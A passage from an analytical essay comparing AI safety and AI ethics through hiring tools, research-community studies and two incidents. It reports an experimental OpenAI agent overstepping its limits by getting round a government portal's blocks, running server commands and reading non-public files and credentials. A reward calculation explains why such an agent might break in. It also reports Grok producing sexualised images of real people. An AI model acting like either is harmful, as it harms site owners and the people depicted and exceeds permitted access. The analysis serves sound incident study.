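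This is partly reasonable, because a developer can't prepare documents for every improper use of its product, and an employer that ignores the terms deserves most of the blame. But the rules also give developers a reason not to find out what their customers do. Colorado's law excludes the maker of a component if somebody builds it into a hiring tool without the maker's actual knowledge, so a maker that asks customers about their plans can take on duties it would have avoided by not asking.

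### Harm that falls between the duties

None of these laws deals properly with what happens when many employers rely on the same model. Suppose the bookkeeper has a 30% chance of an interview at each of ten employers. If they judge her independently, the chance that all ten turn her down is about 3%. If they all use tools built on one model that reacts to her career break in the same way, that chance could be as high as 70%. Each employer's shortlist may be defensible, and each vendor may have checked its own data, so the harm appears only when someone looks at all ten employers together. The model's developer is probably the only company able to measure this harm. Under the Code of Practice, the developer could treat it as a systemic risk, but could also decide that it isn't one.

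Slower changes are even harder to fit into a statute. Recruiters who rely on scores for years may lose the ability to judge an application without one, and an employer that still reads every application may be unable to compete with employers that don't. Researchers in structural risk would count both as harm, but neither involves an incident to report or a single company at fault. The European rules on human oversight help a little by keeping a competent person involved, but they can't make the employer hire enough such people to read 1,000 applications.

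Applicants also have no say in what should raise or lower their scores. The vendor and the employer decide that a career break lowers someone's score, and even the European duty to examine data for bias leaves that choice with them. No law discussed here requires the vendor to consult carers before designing the tool, though they might have explained that a gap in a CV is a poor sign of whether someone can keep accounts.

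## Two incidents examined through all seven frameworks

Like the hypothetical bookkeeper case, two real incidents look very different depending on the framework. In the first, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, a small example of the loss of control that AI safety researchers worry about. In the second, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, which is closer to the usual concerns of AI ethics.

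### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model should have answered from published statistics.

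According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare early on 19 June, Australian time, and turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Researchers use this site to look up aggregate figures from the public health insurance scheme. The site blocked some of the model's requests, but the model found a way around this. It ran commands on the server, read internal files and non-public statistics, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened anyone's medical records.

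Accounts of the rest differ. In its first email to the agency, OpenAI said there was no evidence of access to credentials, but IT-Online reports that the company later listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles at first called the agents' visits to three other government sites "entirely normal". Four days later, OpenAI described attempts to bypass access controls at one of those sites and the use of an exposed access key at another.

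The July break-in at Hugging Face is a close parallel. It also led OpenAI to search its older training records, where it found the Medicare breach.

| Date in Australia (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
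| 11 September | The agency's security team notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI had sent its email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* reports that the company had by then known about the breach for at least four weeks, and that Marles met its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California during that time. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

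On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports him saying that staff chose the inbox because they saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

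The review was still growing, and by then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the search went back to November 2025.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but didn't publish the review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for an AI safety regulator and possibly a crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by one's own model. Legislation is due in 2027. It is unclear whether OpenAI broke existing law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says OpenAI did not,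 but Albanese avoided the question. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Grok's images of real people

In August 2025, xAI gave Grok's image generator a "spicy" setting for sexual content. In late December, xAI's social network, X, let users edit other people's pictures with one click. Users could also reply to a photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many asked it to put women into bikinis or transparent clothing, and some did the same with pictures of children.

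The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million, so the figure for children is extrapolated from roughly 100 images. It did not look at users' requests, so it couldn't say how many of the 3 million images showed real people who had not consented. The New York Times estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. If only a tenth of those were edited photographs of real women, that would be 20,000 a day.

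X changed the system twice. On 9 January 2026 it restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app remained open to everyone. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. It also blocked the generation of such images in places where they were illegal. Reuters journalists then tested Grok on photographs of themselves and colleagues. They reported in early February that it still complied with most of their requests, even when they said the person pictured did not consent.

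Governments acted faster than they had over Medicare, partly because anyone could see the images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January and then ordered xAI to stop. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the EU's law on online platforms, and Ireland's data protection authority did the same in February. The EU's ban on systems that make such images applies from 2 December.

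### What each framework makes of the incidents

An asterisk in the first table marks an explanation similar to one published about the breach. OpenAI called the breach a case of misaligned behaviour. Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told the Straits Times that tests should examine the paths agents take as well as whether they succeed. Australian ministers and Kwon pointed to weak defences. The other entries, including all those for Grok, apply each framework's general approach, and its supporters might dispute them.

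**The Medicare portal**

| Framework | Cause | Evidence to seek | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment* | The model put finding the answer above the limits on how to find it | How training scored the task; repeat tests on imitation websites | Train the model to stop when a site refuses and to admit that it has no answer |
| System safety | An experimental model had live internet access, and nobody noticed in time to stop it | Who could see the run, who could halt it and what set off an alarm | Isolated test environments, and staff on duty who can end a run |
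| Fairness and justice | OpenAI took a risk at the expense of people who had not agreed to it | What the breach cost the agency, and what Medicare patients think of it | Compensation, and a right for website owners to refuse AI agents |
| Evaluation in use* | Tests looked at the agent's answer and too little at its route | A record of every step, including effects on other organisations | Judge the route as well, and hold the model back if it fails |
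| Participatory alignment | OpenAI alone decided how its agents should treat other people's websites | What website owners and the public would accept | Jointly written rules for agents and for disclosure |
| Structural risk | Developers compete to build capable research agents quickly | Internal deadlines; incident rates at several companies | The same duties for every developer |
| Societal resilience* | The portal was outdated, and the agency did not notice the intruder | How long agencies take to detect and repair a weakness | Replace old systems, and use AI to test public websites |

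**Grok's images**

| Framework | Cause | Evidence to seek | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | The model complied with requests that it should have refused | Refusal rates on test photographs; the instructions xAI gave the model | Refusal training, and filters on requests and finished images |
| System safety | Anyone could alter a stranger's photograph and publish it without a check | The hazard analysis before release, and who could have stopped the launch | Remove the editing of people's photographs, or stop automatic posting |
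| Fairness and justice | A company gained attention from a tool whose costs fell mostly on women | Testimony from the people pictured; who received help and how quickly | Withdraw the tool, remove the images and compensate the people harmed |
| Evaluation in use | Nobody found out in time how users would treat one another with the tool | A small trial release; interviews; changes in who posts photographs | Test with hostile users first, and cancel the release if they succeed |
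| Participatory alignment | The people pictured had no say in the rules | Consultation with likely targets, including women in public life | Editing only with the pictured person's consent |
| Structural risk | Chatbots and social networks compete for attention, and permissiveness can attract users | Growth targets; how rivals' rules changed | A ban that applies to all competitors |
| Societal resilience | Platforms and police could not remove images as fast as users made them | Time from complaint to removal; number of surviving copies | Faster removal, shared digital fingerprints of known images and support for victims |

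Some of these causes are guesses that the evidence in the next column might refute. Anthropic told the hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites, although its models had broken into other organisations. That search doesn't show whether competition played a part. An investigator would need to know whether OpenAI's staff had wanted stronger isolation and given it up to save time, much as Uber's engineers gave up emergency braking.

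### Can training teach an agent to accept a refusal?

The technical explanation of the Medicare breach resembles that of the robot and the vase. An agent that is rewarded for giving an answer, but not for admitting that it can't find one, has a reason to try to get around access restrictions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct answer earns 1 point and an honest report of failure earns 0.2. Breaking in produces the answer half the time, but the agent loses 5 points whenever graders notice. If they notice with probability *d*, breaking in earns an average of 0.5 − 5*d* points, so the agent scores higher by stopping and reporting failure only if *d* is above 6%. In June, OpenAI's monitoring missed the breach for weeks. If graders were equally unaware during training, the agent would have learned very little from even a heavy penalty.

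The technical remedy therefore depends on the system safety remedy, since a developer must detect a break-in before penalising it. The training environment also matters, because an agent can learn to respect a refusal on an imitation website, where a mistake harms nobody. OpenAI has since replaced live internet access in these research environments with stored copies of pages.

Stored pages are limited for evaluation in use because they may never refuse a request the way a working portal does, so an agent's good behavior with them doesn't show how it will behave online. A developer would need realistic imitations and then a gradual return to the internet under close monitoring. Johnson's advice to study the agent's path helps at both stages, because an agent could reach the correct figure for skin medicines by a route no agency would allow, and a test that checked only the figure would pass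 it.

### Retraining Grok or withdrawing the tool

For Grok, the remedies conflict more sharply. A technical alignment researcher would want to improve the model's refusals. Supporters of fairness and justice, and many system safety engineers, would question keeping the tool available in the meantime.

The campaign group estimated that Grok produced about 270,000 sexualised images a day. If better training and filters had stopped 99% of them, about 2,700 a day would still have got through. If half of those showed real people without their consent, that would be nearly 10,000 non-consensual images a week. Withdrawing the tool would have stopped all of them on the first day, but it would also have prevented ordinary edits, such as removing a stranger from a holiday photograph.

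X's second change still allowed image editing but barred edits that put real people in revealing clothes. To enforce this rule, software must decide whether the person is real and whether the clothing is too revealing, and users will look for wording that confuses it. The Reuters tests suggest this was a serious weakness. A ban on editing any photograph with a person in it would be cruder but easier to enforce, because the software would only have to detect a person.

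The case for withdrawing first seems much stronger here. The lost benefit is small and people can get it elsewhere, while a published image may be impossible to recall. Retraining could then continue without a deadline, and the company could restore the tool if outsiders failed to break its safeguards. The case would be weaker for a general chatbot with one harmful behavior. Withdrawing all of Grok would have taken away many unrelated uses, and Indonesia and Malaysia did this for only a few weeks.

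The restriction to paying subscribers is another point of disagreement. It has some value as a safeguard, because it probably reduced the number of images and payment details make users easier to trace. But the company was still selling access to a tool that people were using for abuse, and the total number of harmful images could fall without helping a woman whose harasser had a subscription.

A participatory process can't settle this by a simple vote, because users of the tool greatly outnumber the people it targets on any given day, and many users may enjoy it. The person in the picture has to consent, which makes consent closer to a right than to a preference that others can outvote.

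### Weak defences and who should strengthen them

Kwon told the inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. Supporters of societal resilience would largely agree. The portal was a dated system, and a criminal's agent could have found the same weakness and would not have sent an email. The minister responsible has asked for the portal's data to move to a newer government platform. Cyber Daily quotes security agencies' advice to deal with unsupported old systems because attackers can easily exploit them.

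But this advice sounds different when it comes from the company whose agent broke in, because it leaves the agencies to pay for that company's carelessness. A justice researcher would want OpenAI to pay for at least some of the repairs. Australia can replace the portal to protect against attackers and still hold OpenAI responsible for its agent's break-in.

The resilience approach is much harder to accept in the Grok case if it means asking potential victims to defend themselves. A woman can reduce her risk by making her account private or no longer posting photographs, but this would also drive her out of public discussion, which is part of the harm that a justice researcher wants to prevent. Work on resilience is more useful where it places duties on platforms. The American Take It Down Act, for example, requires platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid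 request, though people can still copy the image in that time.

### Punishment and the willingness to look

Australia's proposed offence of failing to prevent harm would change developers' incentives, as a structural risk researcher would want, but it could also discourage developers from searching their own records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by looking back through old training runs, and the agency might never have found it alone. If a company risked prosecution only when it discovered a harm, its lawyers might advise it to keep fewer records and search them less often.

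The Australian government seems aware of the problem. According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly will probably receive some protection from penalties. The protection has to be limited, or a developer could avoid penalties for reckless tests by reporting them quickly. The government could punish the failure to monitor or report more heavily than the incident itself. A developer that kept no usable records would then be worse off than one that found a breach and reported it.

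The Australian government wants AI companies to train models in Australia, partly because officials think this would give them more access and influence. It could therefore be slower to prosecute a company it hopes to attract, which is a reason to give the new regulator some independence from the ministers who negotiate with investors.

### Faster disclosure, and what it would have changed

Supporters of all seven frameworks could endorse faster disclosure of the Medicare breach, for different reasons. Disclosure could help alignment researchers study the agent's behaviour, the agency repair its portal, and competitors check their own agents. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome a mandatory disclosure rule. The Australian review recommended that the government consider one for "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting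 After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

Such a rule would close a gap. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind. California's reporting law is too narrow to cover most of them. Fortune notes that in the EU, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two.

But a deadline starts only when somebody knows about the incident. Services Australia heard on day 83. If OpenAI had reported 15 days after 12 August, it would have heard on day 69, and if OpenAI had reported within two days, on day 56. Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the incident, so better monitoring would have helped far more than faster reporting. The company says its current systems would have detected the activity and called staff to review it urgently. Kwon also told the inquiry that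 OpenAI had alerted New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. But according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, the New South Wales breach that OpenAI disclosed that week dated from June. If this was the same case, the 48 hours began when the breach was discovered, not when it happened.

The agency was also slow. It took about 35 hours to notice the email and four more days to confirm the weakness, and senior officials learned of it only after nine days. A reporting law should therefore name an office that receives reports at any hour and knows whom to call. The law should also allow for mistakes, because an early report may be wrong about something as important as credentials, and a developer that fears punishment for errors will wait until it is certain. Kwon now says it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

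For Grok, the images were public from the start. Outsiders didn't know other things, such as how many requests Grok had refused, what tests xAI had run before the release, and how many complaints it had received. The campaign group had to estimate the scale from a sample, although the company could have counted. Disclosure here would have meant giving regulators and independent researchers access to those records. That access would also have made X's two changes easier to judge without waiting for journalists to test them with photographs of themselves.

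### Where the incidents fit badly

The fairness and justice framework fits the Medicare breach poorly. Comparing how different groups of Australians fared would probably show no difference, since no particular group seems to have lost anything, and Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor. The framework does still raise the question of consent, because an American company exposed a public service in another country to an experimental agent.

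The incident suits participatory alignment even less. OpenAI, ministers and experts all agreed that the agent should not have broken in, so there was no dispute about values for a public discussion to resolve. Public consultation could still help set the rules for disclosure. By Kwon's account, OpenAI had tried to work out a standard for its own voluntary reports and should probably have talked to more people about it.

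System safety fits the breach well because it calls for investigating hazards before anyone is hurt. According to HeadTopics, Burke, the Australian home affairs minister, said the time between when a software weakness is discovered and when it is first exploited had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, the next agent to get into a government system could find something much more sensitive than statistics.

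Technical alignment has the most trouble with the Grok incident, because xAI deliberately made a tool for sexual images and then let people use Grok on strangers' photographs. If xAI's staff expected bikini pictures and accepted them, the model did roughly what they intended, at least in pictures of adults. If they didn't expect them, they overlooked a use that the "spicy" setting made easy to foresee. Either way, xAI made the most important decisions before anyone tried to make the model refuse.

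## Are AI safety and AI ethics separate, and do they compete?

A researcher who studies AI agents like the one that broke into the Medicare portal may never have worked with anyone who studies the abuse of people's photographs. Two teams have used published papers to measure how separate these two groups of researchers are. Both report a wide gap, but in each case the headline figure suggests a wider gap than the rest of the data.

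### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, leaving 6,442. They labeled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and mixed if they came from both. They labeled each author the same way, using the keywords in all of that author's papers.

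The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, which is hard to reconcile with the study's table of authors. The author network contains only the 4,564 people with at least two papers. Of these, 51% were mixed, 27% were pure safety and 22% were pure ethics.

This seems to be because the calculation leaves out the mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. If there were 100 collaborations between a safety specialist and an ethics specialist, those percentages would imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics. Within-field collaborations would then make up 491 of 591, or 83.1%, without counting any that involved a mixed author. The 83.1% therefore describes the specialists, who make up slightly less than half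 of the network.

The separation among specialists is real, since only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within a field if they had paired up at random. The label "mixed" is also broad. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "misinformation" is on the ethics list, so a fairness researcher who writes even once about explaining a model's decisions counts as mixed. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. The 51% shows that many people who publish repeatedly use both vocabularies, but not that they combine the two fields' ideas.

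A second claim, that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, is weak evidence of a divide between them. The matching table appears to count authors, not papers. It shows that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety specialist to an ethics specialist. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, because a few prolific people connect this network however it is divided.

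Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety specialist and one ethics specialist, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, so the fields are somewhat further apart than expected by chance. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics specialists. An ethics specialist is therefore slightly more likely to be linked within five steps to a random safety specialist than to another random ethics specialist.

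The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much AI safety research appears, and co-authorship doesn't show who reads whom.

### Who engages with whose ideas

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what AI safety and AI ethics papers say about each other's field. They took 1,775 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, going back to 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers.

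They distinguish four ways of dealing with the other field:

- Radical confrontation is a direct attempt to discredit it.
- Disengagement is a refusal to discuss its arguments, perhaps in order to get on with technical work.
- In compartmentalised coexistence, the two fields share a conference or a project but talk past each other.
- In critical bridging, researchers set out where they disagree and work together where they can.

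A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. The 95.4% of papers that scored low on both were classed as disengaged. The remaining 163 split as follows.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
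|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 | 32 |

The names of the modes imply more than the scores can show. A paper can score low because it refuses to engage with the other field or because it has no reason to, and a paper on training classifiers with mislabelled photographs has no obvious reason to discuss AI ethics. The disengaged group also includes papers that mention the other field in passing, which were 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers. Confrontation has a similar problem, since a careful paper that rejects the other field's priorities can get the same scores as a hostile one. One paper in this category makes an ordinary empirical objection, that fears of losing control assume AI systems work better than they often do.

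To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are not an independent check, because they had seen the model's answers before revising their scores.

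Only 100 of the 272 papers were a random sample of disengaged papers. If the model had missed a genuine attempt at bridging in 1% of the more than 3,300 disengaged papers, it would have missed over 30 bridging papers, compared with the 59 it found. A random sample of 100 would have more than a one-in-three chance of containing none of them. The exact counts are uncertain, but no plausible correction would make deep engagement common.

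### Shared problems, different worries

One of the researchers also sorted the papers by the risks and remedies in their titles and abstracts. Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one field. Ethics papers covered racial disparity, facial recognition, algorithmic management at work and decisions that people have no way to challenge, and their distinctive remedies included participation and institutional transparency. Safety papers covered catastrophic risk, hidden backdoors in models, outsiders tampering with an agent's rewards, and collusion between AI agents. Their distinctive remedies included studying a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning.

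Other problems appear in both fields, with a different emphasis in each.

| Shared problem | Usual concern in AI ethics | Usual concern in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can explain | Whether people get explanations they can act on | Whether researchers can understand, monitor and control the model |
| Poor benchmarks | Whether tests reveal unfair outcomes | Whether tests reveal failures, misuse and dangerous abilities |
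| Weak governance | Who is liable and accountable | Whether systems are robust and reliable throughout their life |
| Obscure training data | Where the data came from, and whether it is illegal or abusive | What the model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Data that change over time | Whether the model remains fair | Whether the model still performs well |

When researchers engage with the other field, they mostly discuss values and governance. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with technical robustness, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

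A safeguard from one field can cause a harm that the other field studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language had made models biased against marginalised groups. A safety team that measured only toxicity would have judged those methods a success. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that only six of 163 papers were about whether AI systems that are safe individually are safe together. If ten employers' hiring tools all penalised the same career break, that would be a problem of this kind, and it should interest both fields.

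### Does fear of extinction distract from present harm?

Many AI ethics researchers argue that AI safety's talk of human extinction takes attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. After two open letters about extreme risks in the spring of 2023, *Nature* ran an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls this competition for attention and money, real or perceived, the most salient feature of the conflict.

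He points out that the effect could go either way. If attention and money are fixed, one field can gain only at the other's expense, but alarm about extinction could also increase the total. Suppose a funder spends £10 million a year on the social effects of AI, including £4 million on ethics. Because of the alarm, it doubles its budget and gives ethics a quarter of the total. Ethics' share falls from 40% to 25%, but its funding rises to £5 million. If the budget had stayed at £10 million, the same fall in share would have cut its funding to £2.5 million.

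The largest test of the claim is *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three survey experiments on public opinion with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them much more. An earlier experiment by Friedrich, which Häggström summarises, found that reading about AI safety increased support for dealing with problems in AI ethics.

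So worrying about one AI risk does not seem to make the public worry less about others. But survey respondents can worry about every risk at once, whereas a foundation that funds one project has to reject another, and a legislature has limited time for debate. Politicians and funders also take advice from experts and companies, who may care about different risks from the public. People's responses to a few headlines are weak evidence about the effects of years of lobbying.

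There is less evidence about money and politics. Häggström cites Grunewald's 2023 review, in which various measures point to a substantial increase in the attention and resources AI ethics received after the spring letters. However, GPT-4 came out at about the same time and drew widespread attention to AI, so AI ethics might have gained even more without the letters.

Some later legal changes are consistent with the critics' account. The European Union delayed its rules for uses such as hiring but not those for the most capable models, and Colorado dropped its requirement to prevent discrimination while three other states adopted laws on catastrophic risks. These changes don't show that one concern displaced the other, because the EU and Colorado could have delayed or dropped these rules even if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

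Lazar and Nelson observe that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting "trust and safety" teams. This is closer to direct competition because the same employers made both decisions, though they might have cut those teams anyway to save money. Tracking budgets would be a better test. For example, researchers could compare foundations that started to fund work on extinction risk with similar ones that didn't, and see which reduced their grants for work on discrimination.

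### Bender and Häggström on the quarrel

In a 2023 post excerpted by OODA Loop, the linguist Emily Bender objects to calling the disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics a "schism". She argues that the word wrongly implies the two were once a single group. She also objects to treating them as two sides of one debate, because in her view AI ethics studies actual harm while AI safety has "fantasies" about all-powerful machines.

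Bender is right about the history, because the fields grew out of different worries in different institutions. Roytburg and Miller repeatedly use the word "schism", but their own account traces AI safety to philosophers of existential risk and AI ethics to critical theory and the social study of technology. Their data start in 2020, so they couldn't show that the fields were once united. Bender's second point depends on whether the fears are fantasies.

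Olle Häggström thinks they are not. He is a mathematician who says openly that his sympathies lie with AI safety. He argues that machines could, possibly fairly soon, far exceed people in the abilities needed to take over the world, and that they may pursue goals incompatible with human welfare unless developers find a way to prevent it. If that is correct, telling people to stop discussing it would be a serious mistake. He complains that AI ethicists rarely explain which step of the argument they reject.

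Häggström expected each side to be telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The later study found 26 confrontational papers from ethics and six from safety, which fits his impression. Still, safety researchers who already have the attention of ministers and technology companies have less reason to complain about being ignored. His argument also doesn't settle the dispute, because a danger can be real and still receive too large a share of the funding.

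Häggström suggests some psychological reasons why ethicists dismiss extinction, such as a habit of joking about science fiction and a political outlook that has trouble with a disaster that would kill rich and poor alike. He admits this is the most speculative part of his essay, and it is also the least useful, because anyone can invent motives for an opponent. His criticism of his own side is better. Safety researchers, including Häggström, often appealed to the interests of people who might live millions of years from now, which made an urgent danger sound remote. He would rather say that people alive today could die, and he wants to stop calling the risk "long-term" when some forecasts put it within ten years.

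He hopes that the two fields will unite against "accelerationists", who mainly fear that regulation will slow progress. The philosopher Émile Torres instead groups safety researchers with accelerationists, and argues that both have techno-optimistic roots and will race towards superintelligence together as soon as they believe alignment is solved. Dario Amodei's position in 2026 offers some support for both views, since he wants AI to advance more slowly but opposes stopping altogether.

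### What should "safety" cover?

Part of the dispute is over who may call their work "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose that research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. Their definition covers work on bias and privacy as well as catastrophe.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject two narrower definitions of AI safety. The first limits the field to catastrophes caused by future systems. This would exclude much ordinary safety research on current models and separate problems that share a cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because both were in its training data. The second definition limits the field to the methods of safety engineering, which would exclude many proposals for regulation, as well as philosophical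 work on what goals advanced AI might have. They argue that either restriction would lead institutions to pass over useful work for a bad reason.

Their definition doesn't cover all of AI ethics. It leaves out questions about who may legitimately exercise power through AI, what justice requires for people AI has already harmed, and how AI could improve political representation.

Fearnley and Habli start from a common engineering meaning of safety, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. They describe the wider use as "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the spread of words about harm to new and milder cases. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression among children, but people now also use it for adults who shun a colleague. In AI, "safety" has spread to systemic injustice, emotional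 well-being and existential risk. If safety researchers complain that ethicists have borrowed the word, the same complaint also applies to their own use of it for existential risk.

Extinction seems to fit an engineer's idea of harm more easily than injustice does, since it would harm human health on any definition. The speculative cause is new for an engineer, as is the idea that losing control over the future is itself a harm.

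Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is progress. The expansion could encourage developers to look for more kinds of harm and to state which they have dealt with. But an organisation responsible for every harm may do none of its work well. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and help laid-off workers.

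The definition of AI safety affects which experts a government consults, what a safety institute tests and who can apply for a grant. A narrow definition can hinder even the people who most fear extinction. In an earlier review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warned that if safety comes to mean preventing existential risk, people who doubt that risk may resist safety measures in general.

A broad definition of AI safety would allow a discrimination researcher to apply for safety money, but it would not determine who gets it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want funders to rank projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. A committee would then have to compare a small, disputed chance of catastrophe with, for example, the near-certainty that a hiring tool will treat 40,000 people unfairly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophe would not rank higher, and Häggström would presumably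 expect the opposite, so the dispute would continue even if the budgets were merged.

### The case for staying apart

Not everyone who supports bridging AI safety and AI ethics wants them to merge. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend cooperation on particular problems, and leave open whether the two communities or their moral outlooks should merge. Separate communities can pursue different ideas without weakening them to reach a compromise. Open confrontation between them can also be productive, for instance when it reveals whose evidence counts and who decides what is worth funding.

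Fearnley and Habli add that boundaries between fields, even imperfect ones, help people decide who is responsible for what and which methods to use. If "safety" covers every good property of a model, a company can more easily present a general product improvement as progress on safety.

Independence is another reason for some campaigners to keep their distance from AI safety. A researcher on a developer's safety team is badly placed to recommend that the company abandon the product, and someone outside the field may find it easier. A further reason is Brian Chen's worry that the language of safety narrows the available remedies.

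Problems that need expertise from both fields, as the toxicity filters did, are harder to solve when the fields work separately. Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared benchmark that would test whether a model can resist attempts to get round its safeguards while also treating different groups fairly. Building one would take people who know how to attack a model and people who know how to measure discrimination. They could work on it together and still hold separate conferences.
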